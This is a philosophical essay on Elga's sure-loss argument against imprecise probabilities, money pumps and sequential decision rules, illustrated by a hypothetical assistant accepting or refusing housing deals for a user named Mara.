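Elga assumes that you know from the start that both offers are coming, that your opinion of H doesn't change, and that you care only about money and value every dollar equally. Refusing both bets leaves you 5 dollars worse off than taking both, whether or not H is true, and you can see this in advance. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person will take at least one. He doesn't say that you must take both, since someone who is very confident in H would expect to do better with Bet B alone.

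Anyone with a single probability p for H will accept at least one of the bets. Bet A has an expected gain of 15 − 25p, so refusing it makes sense only if p is at least 0.6. Bet B has an expected gain of 25p − 10, so refusing it makes sense only if p is at most 0.4. No value of p meets both conditions. But if your probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8, they include 0.7, at which refusing Bet A makes sense, and 0.3, at which refusing Bet B does. Maximality and the best-on-some rule, applied to one bet at a time, therefore permit you to refuse both.

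A stricter rule could prevent this. The midpoint rule tells you to bet as if the probability of H were 45%, so you take both bets. But you must then value a ticket that pays 100 dollars if H is true at exactly 45 dollars. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to fix a probability of 45%, it would be strange for it to fix a price of 45 dollars. And if exact prices are acceptable, there was little reason to object to exact probabilities. So permissive rules allow a sure loss, and strict rules defeat the purpose of having a range. (Elga also rejects several ways of linking the two choices, through plans, rules about sequences, or opinions that narrow when you act.)

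In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga corrected two claims, one of which was that people who follow the midpoint rule bet just as if they had precise probabilities. Sarah Moss had found a counterexample, and Elga took it to show that the rule was even worse than he had thought. For a similar case, suppose exactly one of three horses will win a race, and your probability for each horse winning ranges from 0 to 100%. Under the midpoint rule, you value a ticket that pays 100 dollars if a given horse wins at 50 dollars, so you would pay 49 dollars apiece for tickets on all three. You would spend 147 dollars and get back 100, whichever horse won.

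The other correction concerns the worst-case rule, and Mara's case shows why it was needed.

### Two deals for Mara

Suppose Mara lives in a flat that scores 4 for quiet and 4 for convenience, with five months left on the lease. The landlord announces two offers, which the assistant must answer one after the other. Deal A opens a gate onto the main road, adding 3 points of convenience but removing 2 of quiet. Deal B closes the lane behind the building to traffic, including the bus, adding 3 points of quiet but removing 2 of convenience.

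Over five months, Mara loses 10 points of quiet and gains 15 of convenience from Deal A, so it is worth 15(1 − w) − 10w, or 15 − 25w. Deal B is worth 25w − 10. These are Elga's formulas with Mara's weight in place of the probability. Together, the deals raise both of the flat's scores from 4 to 5, so they are worth 5 over the five months whatever the value of w.

| What the assistant accepts | Gain at w = 0.1 | Gain at w = 0.5 | Gain at w = 0.8 |
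|---|---|---|---|
| Neither deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deal A only | 12.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Deal B only | −7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Both deals | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Refusing Deal A is best for Mara if w is at least 0.6, as it would be if the late trains had distorted her judgement. Refusing Deal B is best if w is at most 0.4, as it would be if the roadworks had distorted it. An assistant who refuses both deals has relied on a different account of Mara for each refusal, and the two accounts conflict because w can't be both at least 0.6 and at most 0.4.

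Maximality and best-on-some permit the assistant to refuse both deals only because the landlord presents them as two separate choices. If the landlord had asked the assistant to choose among all four combinations at once, both rules would have forbidden this.

Elga notes that some pair of bets will cause this trouble for anyone with an imprecise probability, however narrow the range, but the possible loss grows with the width of the range. Deal A is worth 25(0.6 − w) and Deal B is worth 25(w − 0.4), so the sure gain from taking both is 25 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 5. With other deals of the same size, the two thresholds could be anywhere in Mara's range, and the assistant could pass up a gain of as much as 25 × 0.7, or 17.5. If her admissible weights ran only from 0.44 to 0.48, that gain could be at most 1.

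The worst-case rule does even worse than the permissive rules when the assistant applies it to each deal separately. It requires the assistant to refuse both Deal A, which would leave Mara 5 worse off at a weight of 0.8, and Deal B, which would leave her 7.5 worse off at a weight of 0.1. Rescaling the interpretations doesn't help if the assistant measures gains and losses relative to Mara's present flat, because rescaling can't turn a loss into a gain.

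In 2010, Elga thought this was a general problem for the worst-case rule. He withdrew that claim in the errata, which credit Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, because a worst-case chooser who looks ahead will take both offers. If the assistant has accepted Deal A, adding Deal B changes the worst case from a loss of 5 to a gain of 5, so it will accept Deal B. If it has refused Deal A, it will refuse Deal B as well. The first decision is therefore a choice between gaining 5 and gaining nothing, so the assistant accepts Deal A.

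Looking ahead doesn't help a best-on-some assistant in the same way, because it can't use its rule to predict its own next choice. The rule allows it to accept or decline Deal B, whatever it did about Deal A.

### Swapping one flat for another

In the two deals, the assistant fails to get Mara something she could have had, but it can also lose something she already has. Suppose Mara holds flat X (10, 0), and someone offers to swap it for Y (0, 10). The assistant may accept, because Y is at least as good for her at weights up to 0.5. Someone then offers to swap Y for a slightly noisier flat in X's building (9, 0). The assistant may accept this too, because 9w is at least 10(1 − w) when w is at least 10/19, or about 0.53. Mara started with a flat worth 10w and now has one worth 9w, which is less at every admissible weight.

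This is a simple money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to give up something they could have kept and get nothing in return. The two swaps rely on different weights, as the two refusals did.

If Mara's preferences are indeterminate, then at every weight at least one of the swaps was a mistake, because the first was a mistake at weights above 0.5 and the second at weights below 10/19. So it is determinately true that the assistant made a mistake, though neither swap was determinately a mistake. If the flats are strictly incomparable, neither swap was a mistake on its own, and any fault must lie in making both.

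In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) argues that the standard money-pump argument for requiring transitive preferences works if rational preferences must be complete but may be indeterminate, and fails if they may be incomplete.

Peterson adds a third swap to make the loss more visible. In Mara's case, she starts with X+, which is X with the bus service. The assistant swaps X+ for Y, which is permitted because Y is at least as good at weights up to 9/19. It then swaps Y for X, which is permitted because X is at least as good at weights of 0.5 or more. Finally, someone offers X+ in exchange for X and a small fee. Mara determinately prefers X+ to X, by at least 0.2 at every weight, so if the fee is worth only 0.1 to her, the assistant should pay it. Mara then has the flat she started with but has lost the fee.

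Peterson argues against Hare's prospectism, which permits all three swaps. He thinks we should reject a theory if it permits choices that we know in advance will lead to a sure loss.

One reply, which Peterson attributes to Nicolas Espinoza, is that you should swap only if the new option is equally good or better. An assistant who follows this advice will keep X+ and never enter the pump. But the assistant will also refuse both of the landlord's deals, because neither is determinately an improvement or an equal exchange, and Mara will miss the 5 points she would have gained by taking them together.

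### Settling the matter by a fixed vote

Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, proposes a different reply, which is to treat every possible complete ranking as a ballot instead of letting the assistant choose which one to act on. If we know only that X+ is better than X, there are three ways to rank the flats without ties. One voting method, the Borda count, gives each flat 2 points for coming first, 1 for second and 0 for third.

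| Ranking | Points for X+ | Points for Y | Points for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X+, then Y, then X | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Y, then X+, then X | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| X+, then X, then Y | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 1 |

X+ wins the vote, so the assistant never gives it up and the pump can't start. Kaivanto allows other voting methods, but the assistant must stick to one and not break ties at random.

This stops the pump, but the vote is a poor guide to what Mara wants. It counts the three rankings equally, although the first is correct only at weights between 9/19 and 0.5, which make up less than 4% of her range. The result also depends on which inferior flats are on the list, even though nobody would choose them. If the list contains X, Y and a slightly worse version of X, X wins by the same 5 points to 3. If it contains a slightly worse version of Y instead, Y wins.

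The assistant must also hold a single vote on all the flats. If it votes separately on each pair as the offers arrive, X+ ties with Y, and Y ties with X. An assistant that always breaks ties in favour of the new flat would then make all of Peterson's swaps, even though its method isn't random.

Ensemble prospectism is a strict rule, so it also faces Elga's objection that strict rules make the range pointless. Kaivanto answers that voting gives a better-than-even chance of picking the option with the higher utility. The reasoning comes from a puzzle in which you see one of two unknown numbers and must guess whether it is the larger. You can guess correctly more than half the time by comparing it with a random third number, because the third number will sometimes fall between the other two. Kaivanto gives X a similar role in the choice between X+ and Y. But this argument treats the person's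 preferences as settled but unknown, and Mara's are indeterminate.

### Being allowed to lose and being bound to lose

Nobody using a permissive rule has to lose in these examples. The assistant could have taken both deals or kept X. Gustafsson and Espinoza call Peterson's kind of pump non-forcing, because the victim may refuse at some step.

The traditional money pump differs in that the agent prefers what they pay for at each step. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by Gustafsson, opens with a job candidate who has an offer of a full professorship at 5,000 dollars but prefers an assistant professorship at 6,000. The candidate pays the dean 20 dollars to swap the contracts. If the candidate also prefers some third contract to the assistant professorship, and the original contract to the third, two more payments will return them to the original contract.

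Even if a permissive rule is harmless when the assistant uses it sensibly, the rule doesn't tell the assistant how to do so. Suppose the assistant tosses a fair coin over each of the landlord's deals, since the rule permits either answer. It will refuse both deals a quarter of the time, and over ten such pairs it has a 94% chance of doing so at least once. On average, it gets Mara 2.5 at every weight, half of the 5 she would get from taking both deals. So tossing a coin is determinately worse for her than taking both deals, even though it doesn't always produce a sure loss.

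Gustafsson also argues that someone with incomplete preferences can be bound to lose. The argument relies on a principle of precaution, by which you shouldn't continue if doing so might lead, through choices that aren't irrational, to something worse than you could have now, and can't lead to anything you prefer. An assistant following this principle wouldn't swap X for Y if it knew that the (9, 0) flat was coming. But Gustafsson has designed a longer series of offers in which following the principle causes the loss.

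Suppose Mara holds X and the assistant knows that four offers are coming. The first is to pay a fee worth 0.1 and keep X. The second is to pay a fee worth 0.2 and keep X. The third is to swap X for Y for free, and the fourth is to swap X for Y with a fee worth 0.1. Accepting any offer ends the series, and refusing all four leaves Mara with X for free. The assistant reasons backwards:

1. At the fourth offer, Mara has no determinate preference between X and Y with a fee, so the assistant might choose either.
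2. At the third offer, refusing Y might therefore lead to Y with a fee, which is worse, and can't lead to anything she determinately prefers. Precaution tells the assistant to accept Y.
3. At the second offer, the choice is therefore between X with the larger fee and Y. The assistant might choose either.
4. At the first offer, refusing might therefore lead to X with the larger fee, and can't lead to anything she determinately prefers to X with the smaller fee. Precaution tells the assistant to pay the smaller fee.

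So the assistant pays for a flat that Mara already has. The obvious objection is that it could refuse all four offers, since it will be the one making the later choice it is guarding against. Gustafsson defends precaution by considering someone who has already gone through a shorter pump and ended up worse off. On this argument, they should regret the first choice, because the better option was gone by the second. Whether the first choice was rational can't depend on what they did afterwards, so it would have been irrational even if they had then chosen well.

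An assistant using the best-on-some rule can reject the second step. At a weight of 0.8, X is worth 8 to Mara, Y is worth 2, and Y with the fee is worth 1.9. Refusing Y at the third offer is then better for her if the assistant has at least a 2% chance of keeping X at the fourth. The rule therefore permits refusing, and the argument for paying the fee fails. Precaution depends only on whether one result is determinately better than another, not on how much Mara could gain on some interpretations. The case against the best-on-some rule must therefore rely on losses that the rule permits.

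*There are no coherence theorems* says that people who work on AI safety often use money-pump arguments to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have preferences that satisfy the standard axioms, including completeness. It objects that these arguments depend on substantive assumptions, which could be false.

### Is refusing both a mistake?

Some philosophers who allow imprecise probabilities accept that a rational person may refuse both of Elga's bets. Levi embraced this consequence. As Elga reports, Levi thought that a rational person need not use the same probability for both choices, and that requiring this would impose an "excessive rigidity" on our judgements over time. Seidenfeld retells a saying attributed to General George Marshall, that a coward is someone who won't bet on an event or against it, even at odds of two to one. Seidenfeld declined to say whether imprecise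 probabilities are cowardly, but was "sure that cowards may be rational".

Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument. He can only ask readers to vividly imagine a person who cares about nothing but money, knows both offers in advance, never changes their mind about H, and still turns down a free 5 dollars.

The disagreement is partly about whether we should judge choices one at a time. In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, Levi argues that the threat of becoming a money pump doesn't prove that circular preferences are irrational. According to *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), Levi accepted arguments from sure loss only when the person faces all the offers at once. On this view, refusing both of the landlord's deals is irrational if they come as a package, but needn't be if they come one after the other.

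Wlodek Rabinowicz, who wrote that paper, disagrees with Levi but doesn't think such arguments prove irrationality either. Rabinowicz thinks they show that if you want to be able to make your choices without coordinating them, you had better satisfy the constraints that would protect you from a sure loss. Rabinowicz's earlier *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) suggests that the rationality of an action doesn't depend on how it fits into a longer series.

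Levi's position is easier to accept when the second offer comes as a surprise or when the person's opinion changes between offers. If Mara comes to love quiet after the assistant has sensibly accepted a noisier flat, the assistant hasn't made a mistake. Elga's assumptions rule out both cases. His assumption that every dollar counts equally matters less, as he says. Similarly, the two deals together give Mara a quieter and more convenient flat, so she should want both deals on any formula that gives some value to quiet and some to convenience.

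Even if Levi is right about rationality, Mara can still complain that she asked the assistant to find her a good place to live and it knowingly passed up a flat that was better in both respects. She doesn't have to claim that either refusal was irrational.

### Where belief and preference differ

Elga's argument carries over to Mara because her weight enters the arithmetic the same way a probability does. The objection to strict rules carries over too, since an exact exchange rate between quiet and convenience is as hard to justify for her as an exact price for the toothpaste ticket. But Elga's conclusion that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities would help her assistant little even if it applied to preferences, because it wouldn't determine which weight she ought to have. Elga acknowledges that a rule for imprecise probabilities could be meant as advice for people who fall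 short of perfect rationality, in which case the argument doesn't count against it. An assistant serving someone like Mara needs such advice, but the assistant still has to avoid passing up the 5 points.

Another difference is that evidence can settle H but not w. If H is the claim that it will rain tomorrow, the person who refused both bets will know by tomorrow evening which refusal cost them 15 dollars, but no evidence will ever show which of the assistant's two refusals was the mistake.

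The newest money pump on the belief side, from Elga and Gustafsson's *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (2026), depends on learning. It applies to people with complete preferences who care about how clear their evidence is. The worst-case rule can produce such preferences. Suppose someone would rather bet on a coin landing heads than on there being extraterrestrial life, and would also rather bet against heads than against extraterrestrial life. They are about to learn whether the two claims match, meaning that both are true or both are false.

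If the claims match, a bet on heads pays the same as a bet on life, and a bet against heads pays the same as a bet against life. If they don't match, a bet on heads pays the same as a bet against life, and a bet against heads pays the same as a bet on life. Beforehand, the person preferred betting on heads to betting on life, and betting against heads to betting against life. Suppose that, on learning that the claims don't match, they would find the bet on life at least as good as the bet on heads. Then they will lose their first preference whatever they learn, because the two bets are equivalent if the claims match. If they would instead still prefer the bet on heads, they must also prefer the equivalent bet against life to the bet against heads, so they will lose their second preference whatever they learn.

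Elga and Gustafsson show that anyone who can foresee such a reversal will pay to avoid it. Such a person knows that they will trade their preferred bet away after hearing the news, so they accept a small penalty to keep a version of it without hearing the news. They could have kept the original bet for free by hearing the news and then refusing to trade.

Mara's weight can't replace extraterrestrial life in this argument, because nothing the assistant could learn would settle what the weight is. But a worst-case assistant can still face a reversal over an ordinary coin toss. The housing office's coin gives Mara X on heads. Under the worst-case rule, Y was better than Z for tails before the toss, but Z was better than Y in a direct choice. Suppose the assistant has named Y and will be allowed to swap it for Z if the coin lands tails. If it looks ahead, it will pay a fee worth 0.1 to remove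 that option, which leaves Mara with 4.9 at every weight instead of as little as 2.5. It could have given her 5 by keeping the option and not swapping. Looking ahead therefore protects this assistant from Elga's two bets but not from every sure loss.

A bookmaker who knows tomorrow's weather can take money from anyone, however rational, so arguments from sure loss usually assume, as Rabinowicz notes, that the bookmaker knows no more than the person betting. In Mara's case, nobody can have inside information about w. To exploit the assistant, the person making the offers needs to know only how it tends to choose when its rule permits several options.

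Such habits can be easy to spot. Suppose the assistant is software that gives more weight to whatever Mara complained about most recently. A letting agency could offer Y in exchange for X after a week of late trains, then offer the (9, 0) flat in exchange for Y after a week of roadworks. The assistant would accept both offers. The same trades could also happen by chance if the late trains, roadworks and vacancies came in that order.

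## Looking ahead: planning and judging whole sequences

An assistant that refuses both of the landlord's deals knows from the start that both are coming, so it could think about Deal B before it answers Deal A. Many replies to Elga's argument build on this idea. They differ on what thinking ahead involves, and some versions of it don't prevent Mara's loss.

### Three ways to face a series of choices

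A myopic chooser makes each decision without considering later ones. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will do later and picks the best first step given that prediction. A resolute chooser picks the best plan for the whole series at the start and keeps to it, even at steps where they would otherwise choose differently.

The thought experiment known as Parfit's hitchhiker shows how sophisticated and resolute choosers differ. You are stranded in a desert, and a driver who is very good at reading people will take you to town only if you are going to pay on arrival. Once you are in town, paying gains you nothing. If you are a sophisticated chooser, you predict that you won't pay, the driver sees this, and you stay in the desert. If you are a resolute chooser, you plan to pay, get the lift and pay.

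It also matters whether you choose a whole plan once or choose again at each step. Maximality and best-on-some would forbid refusing both deals if the assistant had to choose among all four combinations at once, but the landlord wants two separate answers. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that in this situation nobody chooses between whole pairs. The assistant first chooses whether to accept Deal A, with Deal B still to come either way. By the second step, Deal A is already settled. "Both" and "neither" are never options at the same moment, so a ban on dominated options doesn't by itself stop the assistant from ending up with neither.

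### Predicting the answer to Deal B

Sophisticated choosers use backward induction. They work out the last decision first, then treat its result as fixed when considering the one before. Here the last decision is Deal B. The best-on-some rule allows either answer, so the assistant has to base its prediction on something else. If it is certain what it will do, there are four possibilities.

| What the assistant expects to do about Deal B | Result of accepting A | Result of refusing A | May it refuse A? |
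|---|---|---|---|
| Accept B either way | Both deals: 5 | B only: 25w − 10 | Yes, refusing is better above 0.6 |
| Refuse B either way | A only: 15 − 25w | Neither: 0 | Yes, refusing is better above 0.6 |
| Accept B only if it accepted A | Both deals: 5 | Neither: 0 | No, accepting is better at every weight |
| Accept B only if it refused A | A only: 15 − 25w | B only: 25w − 10 | Yes, refusing is better above 0.5 |

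So the rule forbids refusing Deal A only if the assistant expects to accept Deal B after accepting Deal A and to refuse it after refusing Deal A. If the assistant expects to refuse Deal B either way, the rule still permits it to refuse Deal A, even though it can see that this will leave Mara with nothing. Taking both deals would be better for her at every weight, but the assistant doesn't expect to take both even if it accepts Deal A. In effect, it is choosing between Deal A alone and nothing, and at a weight of 0.8 Deal A alone would leave Mara 5 worse off.

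An assistant that is unsure of its later answer can use probabilities. Let d be the chance that it will accept Deal B if it accepts Deal A, minus the chance that it will accept Deal B if it refuses Deal A. Compared with refusing Deal A, accepting it then gains Mara

15 − 25w + d(25w − 10)

At a weight of 0.8 this comes to 10d − 5, so refusing is still allowed unless d is above 0.5. The assistant's probability of accepting Deal B would have to be more than 50 percentage points higher in one case than in the other, although Deal B is worth the same to Mara in both. If the assistant intends to toss a coin over Deal B either way, d is 0 and looking ahead makes no difference.

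Prediction works better against the two swaps that took Mara from X to Y and then to the slightly noisier (9, 0) flat. If the assistant is certain it would accept the second swap, it will refuse the first, which would amount to exchanging X for a worse version of X. But it has to be almost certain, because even a 2% chance of keeping Y makes the first swap worthwhile at a weight of 0.1, where Y is worth 9 to Mara and X only 1.

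In July 2026, Vasco Grilo posted a summary of Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the discussion, Michael St Jules argued that backward induction protects people with imprecise probabilities. Accepting Bet A ensures that you don't refuse both bets, which could otherwise happen unless you can guarantee that you will accept Bet B. Accepting Bet A therefore sometimes turns out better. In the remaining cases you can't rank the results, so St Jules would ignore those cases.

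In a reply worked out with the AI model Claude, Grilo objected that accepting Bet A comes out better only if you would accept Bet B after accepting Bet A and refuse it after refusing Bet A. Someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two offers of Bet B so differently.

This is right about fixed policies, but it leaves out chance. Suppose the assistant would decide on Deal B by tossing one coin if it had accepted Deal A and a separate coin if it had refused. The coins would then have a one-in-four chance of giving Mara both deals in the first case and neither in the second, which is enough for St Jules's argument. But if the same coin would decide in both cases, that combination can't occur and the argument fails. The right answer to Deal A surely doesn't depend on which coin the assistant would have tossed in a situation that never happened. Ignoring results that nobody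 can rank is also risky in general, since Francis and Gustafsson showed that it can make preferences between gambles circular.

### Rules that make the prediction possible

The worst-case rule does supply the prediction that the best-on-some rule lacks, which is why a worst-case chooser who looks ahead takes both deals.

Chandler uses this result against Elga. Elga's argument needs two claims: that a rational person who knows what is coming accepts at least one bet, and that no good rule for imprecise probabilities guarantees this. Chandler thinks Elga established neither, partly because Elga values each bet without considering what the person will do about the other. Chandler also proposes a weaker version of the first claim, limited to people who are certain that they will choose rationally at the second step, keep the same opinion of H, and remember their first choice. Chandler proves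 that the worst-case rule satisfies this weaker version. Best-on-some and maximality violate it, as does interval dominance, a more permissive rule that forbids an option only if its highest value is below some rival's lowest value.

This result helps defenders of imprecise probabilities more than it helps the assistant. It shows that one rule for imprecise probabilities can avoid refusing both bets, but this is the rule whose verdicts on Mara's flats changed with the scale. The result also doesn't solve the problem for the permissive rules, which were attractive because they don't settle choices that Mara's preferences leave open.

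Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that people with imprecise probabilities can usually predict their own choices. You would happily pay 1 cent for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains in London at midday on some distant date, and you would refuse to pay 99 cents for it. At 45 cents you might waver, and whatever you did, you could easily have done the opposite with the same evidence and desires. Mahtani takes this instability to be typical of imprecise probabilities. If that is right, someone facing Bet A usually can't predict what they will do about Bet B, and any reply to Elga that relies on such a prediction misdescribes the people it is meant to defend.

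Mahtani therefore makes Elga's challenge harder, because a good rule must now leave room for unstable choices as well as explain why refusing both bets is foolish. The worst-case rule with foresight doesn't leave room for unstable choices, and the permissive rules don't explain why refusing both bets is foolish. Elga's own view also has trouble meeting both requirements. If having precise probabilities makes a person's choices stable, then almost everyone is irrational in the everyday sense in which refusing both bets is stupid. If precise probabilities are compatible with unstable choices, they don't explain why refusing both bets is a mistake.

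Programming software with a fixed habit doesn't escape Mahtani's objection, because the result can still depend on which option the landlord presents as the offer. Suppose the assistant accepts any offer that the best-on-some rule leaves open, and correctly predicts that it will. It will accept both deals, and it will turn down the first swap because it predicts that it would accept the second. But if the landlord announces that both changes to the building will go ahead unless the assistant opts out, and offers the two opt-outs one after the other, the same assistant will accept both opt-outs. Mara then gets neither deal, even though the assistant predicted its own behaviour perfectly.

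### Plan, Sequence and the case of Sally

The assistant could settle a later choice in advance instead of predicting it. Elga considers two such proposals, which he calls Plan and Sequence.

Under Plan, a rational person who acts also plans later actions that fit the present one, and follows that plan unless something unforeseen happens. A rational person who refuses Bet A therefore plans to accept Bet B. Under Sequence, which doesn't involve plans, a series of actions can be irrational even when each action in it is rational, and refusing both bets is such a series. Both proposals still allow a person to refuse Bet B when nobody has offered them Bet A, so they combine strictness and freedom in the way defenders of imprecise probabilities want.

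Elga's objection concerns Sally, who cares only about money and whose probability for H is very imprecise. In the first situation, she has refused Bet A and is now offered Bet B. In the second, Bet B is the only bet she is offered. In both, her opinion of H is the same, accepting Bet B would either gain her 15 dollars or lose her 10, and refusing it would leave her money unchanged. But under Plan, she may refuse Bet B only in the second situation. Elga thinks the same choices must be rationally permissible in both situations, because they are alike in every respect she cares about.

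The same goes for Sequence. It counts refusing Bet B as a rational action in both situations, but in the first situation refusing would complete an irrational series, so Sally can't refuse and remain perfectly rational.

A defender of Plan could say that the situations differ because Sally would be breaking a plan in the first one. Elga replies that if she minds breaking plans, she cares about something besides money, which changes the example. If she doesn't mind, he argues, a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

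Defenders of resolute choice, such as Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, answer that people who keep their plans do better at satisfying their own desires. For example, the hitchhiker who pays gets out of the desert. Michael Bratman objects that this resembles rule worship, the long-criticized practice of following a useful rule even where breaking it would do more good. A hitchhiker who has reached town has already had the lift, so paying only costs money.

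That complaint is weaker in Mara's case than in the hitchhiker's. The hitchhiker has to do something they would clearly rather not. An assistant that refused Deal A and planned to accept Deal B only has to choose between two answers that Mara's preferences leave open, and it has to choose one somehow. If it follows its plan, Mara never ends up with a dominated result, as she sometimes would if it tossed a coin.

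Elga could still reply that this is a reason to have the habit of keeping plans but doesn't show what is wrong with a single lapse. Considered on its own, refusing Deal B at the second step is no worse than it would have been without Deal A. I don't think the resolute chooser can fully answer this on Sally's behalf. But someone deciding how an assistant should work is choosing a habit, so a good argument for the habit is enough.

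Mahtani thinks Plan and Sequence are the replies that meet the harder challenge, provided they don't apply to every series of choices. Suppose you buy two of the rain tickets at ten o'clock, for 50 and 51 cents. Five minutes later the bookmaker returns, says the slips have blown away and offers you the same tickets again. This time you refuse both. You have changed course without new evidence, but you have done nothing foolish. Mahtani suggests that a series might count as a sequence only if you see its parts as one larger action, or that only some situations call for a plan. A simpler test would be whether the choices add up to a dominated result. Refusing both the landlord's deals does, but refusing the replacement tickets only leaves you without a bet you were free to decline.

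### A rule that considers only the future

Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, accepts Elga's point about Sally but still finds a rule that avoids the loss. Sally's case shows at most that the answer to Bet B mustn't depend on what happened to Bet A, so the answer to Bet A can still depend on the fact that Bet B is coming.

A sequence is admissible if it is best on at least one interpretation. For the landlord's deals, every combination is admissible except refusing both. Deal A alone is best at weights up to 0.4, both deals from 0.4 to 0.6, and Deal B alone from 0.6 upwards. Sud's rule forbids any action that doesn't begin an admissible sequence. It also forbids an action that might lead, through later choices the rule allows, to an inadmissible sequence, if some alternative action carries no such risk.

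If the assistant accepts Deal A, Mara gets both deals or Deal A alone, and both results are admissible. If it refuses Deal A, she might get neither, which is inadmissible. So it must accept Deal A, and it may then accept or refuse Deal B. To plan this way, the assistant only has to know which answers to Deal B the rule will allow, not which one it will give.

Sud proves that the rule works for any finite series of two-way choices between bets on the same claim, as long as the person knows what is coming and doesn't change their mind. The proof carries over to deals that depend on Mara's weight. Each deal has a threshold weight at which accepting and refusing are equally good, which is 0.6 for Deal A and 0.4 for Deal B. For the last deal whose threshold lies in Mara's range, both answers are best at that threshold. At every earlier step, the rule makes the assistant choose whatever is best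 at that same weight, and any later deal has only one acceptable answer. The whole series is therefore best at one admissible weight, which means no other series dominates it.

The proof also shows a drawback of the rule. Because Deal B comes last, the assistant has to answer Deal A as if Mara's weight were 0.4. If the landlord reversed the order, the assistant would have to treat her weight as 0.6 when answering Deal B, and so accept it. Sud acknowledges that the order matters and isn't troubled by it. But the last offer determines the answer to the earlier one even when the last offer is trivial. Suppose that, after Deal A, the landlord will offer only 0.03 points of quiet in exchange for 0.07 points of convenience. This offer has a threshold of 0.7 and can't make a difference of more than 0.06 to Mara. Deal A is a bad bargain at a weight of 0.7, so the rule requires the assistant to refuse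 it, although it would be worth 12.5 to her at a weight of 0.1.

Another objection supposes that Annie answers the first bet and her twin, Anjali, answers the second. Anjali has the same opinion of H and cares only about how much money Annie gets. Sud's rule lets Annie refuse the first bet because she won't be making the second choice, even though her money depends on the two answers in the same way as before. Sud replies that judgements of rationality do seem to depend on who is acting. That may be so when people choose for themselves, but it is a poor answer for Mara, because both decisions affect her even if one assistant handles Deal A and a colleague handles Deal B.

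Sud also gives a harder puzzle that a natural extension of the rule can't solve. A contestant picks one of Doors 1, 2 and 3, then one of Doors 4, 5 and 6, and receives the total of the two prizes. The prizes depend on a claim q, and the contestant's probability for q ranges from 0 to 1.

| Door | If q is true | If q is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 | $5 |
| 2 | $5 | $10 |
| 3 | $8 | $7 |
| 4 | $4 | −$4 |
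| 5 | −$4 | $4 |
| 6 | $2 | $2 |

At the second step, each of Doors 4, 5 and 6 is best on some probability, so the contestant may pick any of them. That makes every first choice risky:

- Door 1 followed by Door 5 pays 5 dollars if q is true and 9 if it is false, when Door 2 followed by Door 6 would have paid 7 or 12.
- Door 2 followed by Door 4 pays 9 or 6, when Door 1 followed by Door 6 would have paid 11 or 7.
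- Door 3 followed by Door 5 pays 4 or 11, which is also less than 7 or 12.

A simpler puzzle, which Sud credits to Seamus Bradley, has the same structure. In terms of the flats, suppose the agency will cut the rent on either X or Y. Today the assistant must say which cut it wants, and tomorrow it must choose a flat. Whichever cut it asks for, it may still take the other flat at full rent, when Mara could have had that flat for less. Looking ahead doesn't help, since both first steps carry this risk. A resolute assistant avoids it by choosing a flat today, asking for the cut on that flat, and taking it tomorrow.

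### Judging the pair without judging the parts

Susanna Rinard holds that permissibility can itself be indeterminate, which leads to another verdict on the two bets. Bradley (2018) explains how this works in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*. Refusing Bet A is permissible on some probabilities and not on others, so it is indeterminate whether you may refuse it. The same is true of Bet B. But refusing both is not permissible on any probability, so it is determinately impermissible.

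This looks like Sequence, but it avoids the Sally objection. Refusing Bet B has the same indeterminate status whether or not she has refused Bet A. The pair of refusals is wrong because at least one of them is wrong on every probability, so we need no special principle about sequences. In Mara's case, this fits the earlier verdict that the assistant had determinately made a mistake, though neither swap was determinately the mistake.

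After refusing Deal A, the assistant still has to answer Deal B, and it learns only that it is indeterminate whether it may refuse that deal too. Williams's advice permits any act that is not determinately impermissible, so an assistant that follows it may refuse Deal B. Rinard's view therefore explains well, after the fact, what went wrong, but it gives no guidance on how to avoid it.

Bradley's own objection to both Rinard and Sud uses Ellsberg's urn, in which a third of the balls are red. You will draw twice, putting the first ball back, and you must place both bets before either draw. You can bet on red or on blue for the first draw, and against red or against blue for the second. Many people would bet on red and then against red, because they know the chances of those bets. But betting on red is best only if the chance of blue is at most 1/3, and betting against red is best only if it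 is at least 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the two options for each draw are equally good, which doesn't explain a firm preference. Bradley concludes that these theories can't account for such preferences, which are one of the usual reasons for allowing imprecise probabilities.

This probably matters less for Mara. Bradley suggests that a defender might distinguish Elga's bets, which depend on a single fact, from Ellsberg's, which depend on separate draws. The landlord's deals both depend on the same weight, so they are closer to Elga's case. That weight also has no hidden value to be cautious about.

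Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of choices without them. As Bradley describes their position, a theory should be rejected if it requires you to take a sure loss, but not merely because it permits one. The best-on-some rule passes this test with the landlord's deals. The test may be the right one for calling someone irrational, but it is a low standard for acting on Mara's behalf, since an assistant that tosses a coin over each deal also passes.

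### When planning and choosing step by step agree

Engineers and statisticians have studied the related question of whether working backwards from the last decision can replace comparing every whole plan. Comparing whole plans soon becomes unmanageable, since twenty yes-or-no offers allow more than a million sequences. It is much easier to start from the last decision, discard the bad continuations, and work backwards with what is left, but this might discard a plan that was good as a whole.

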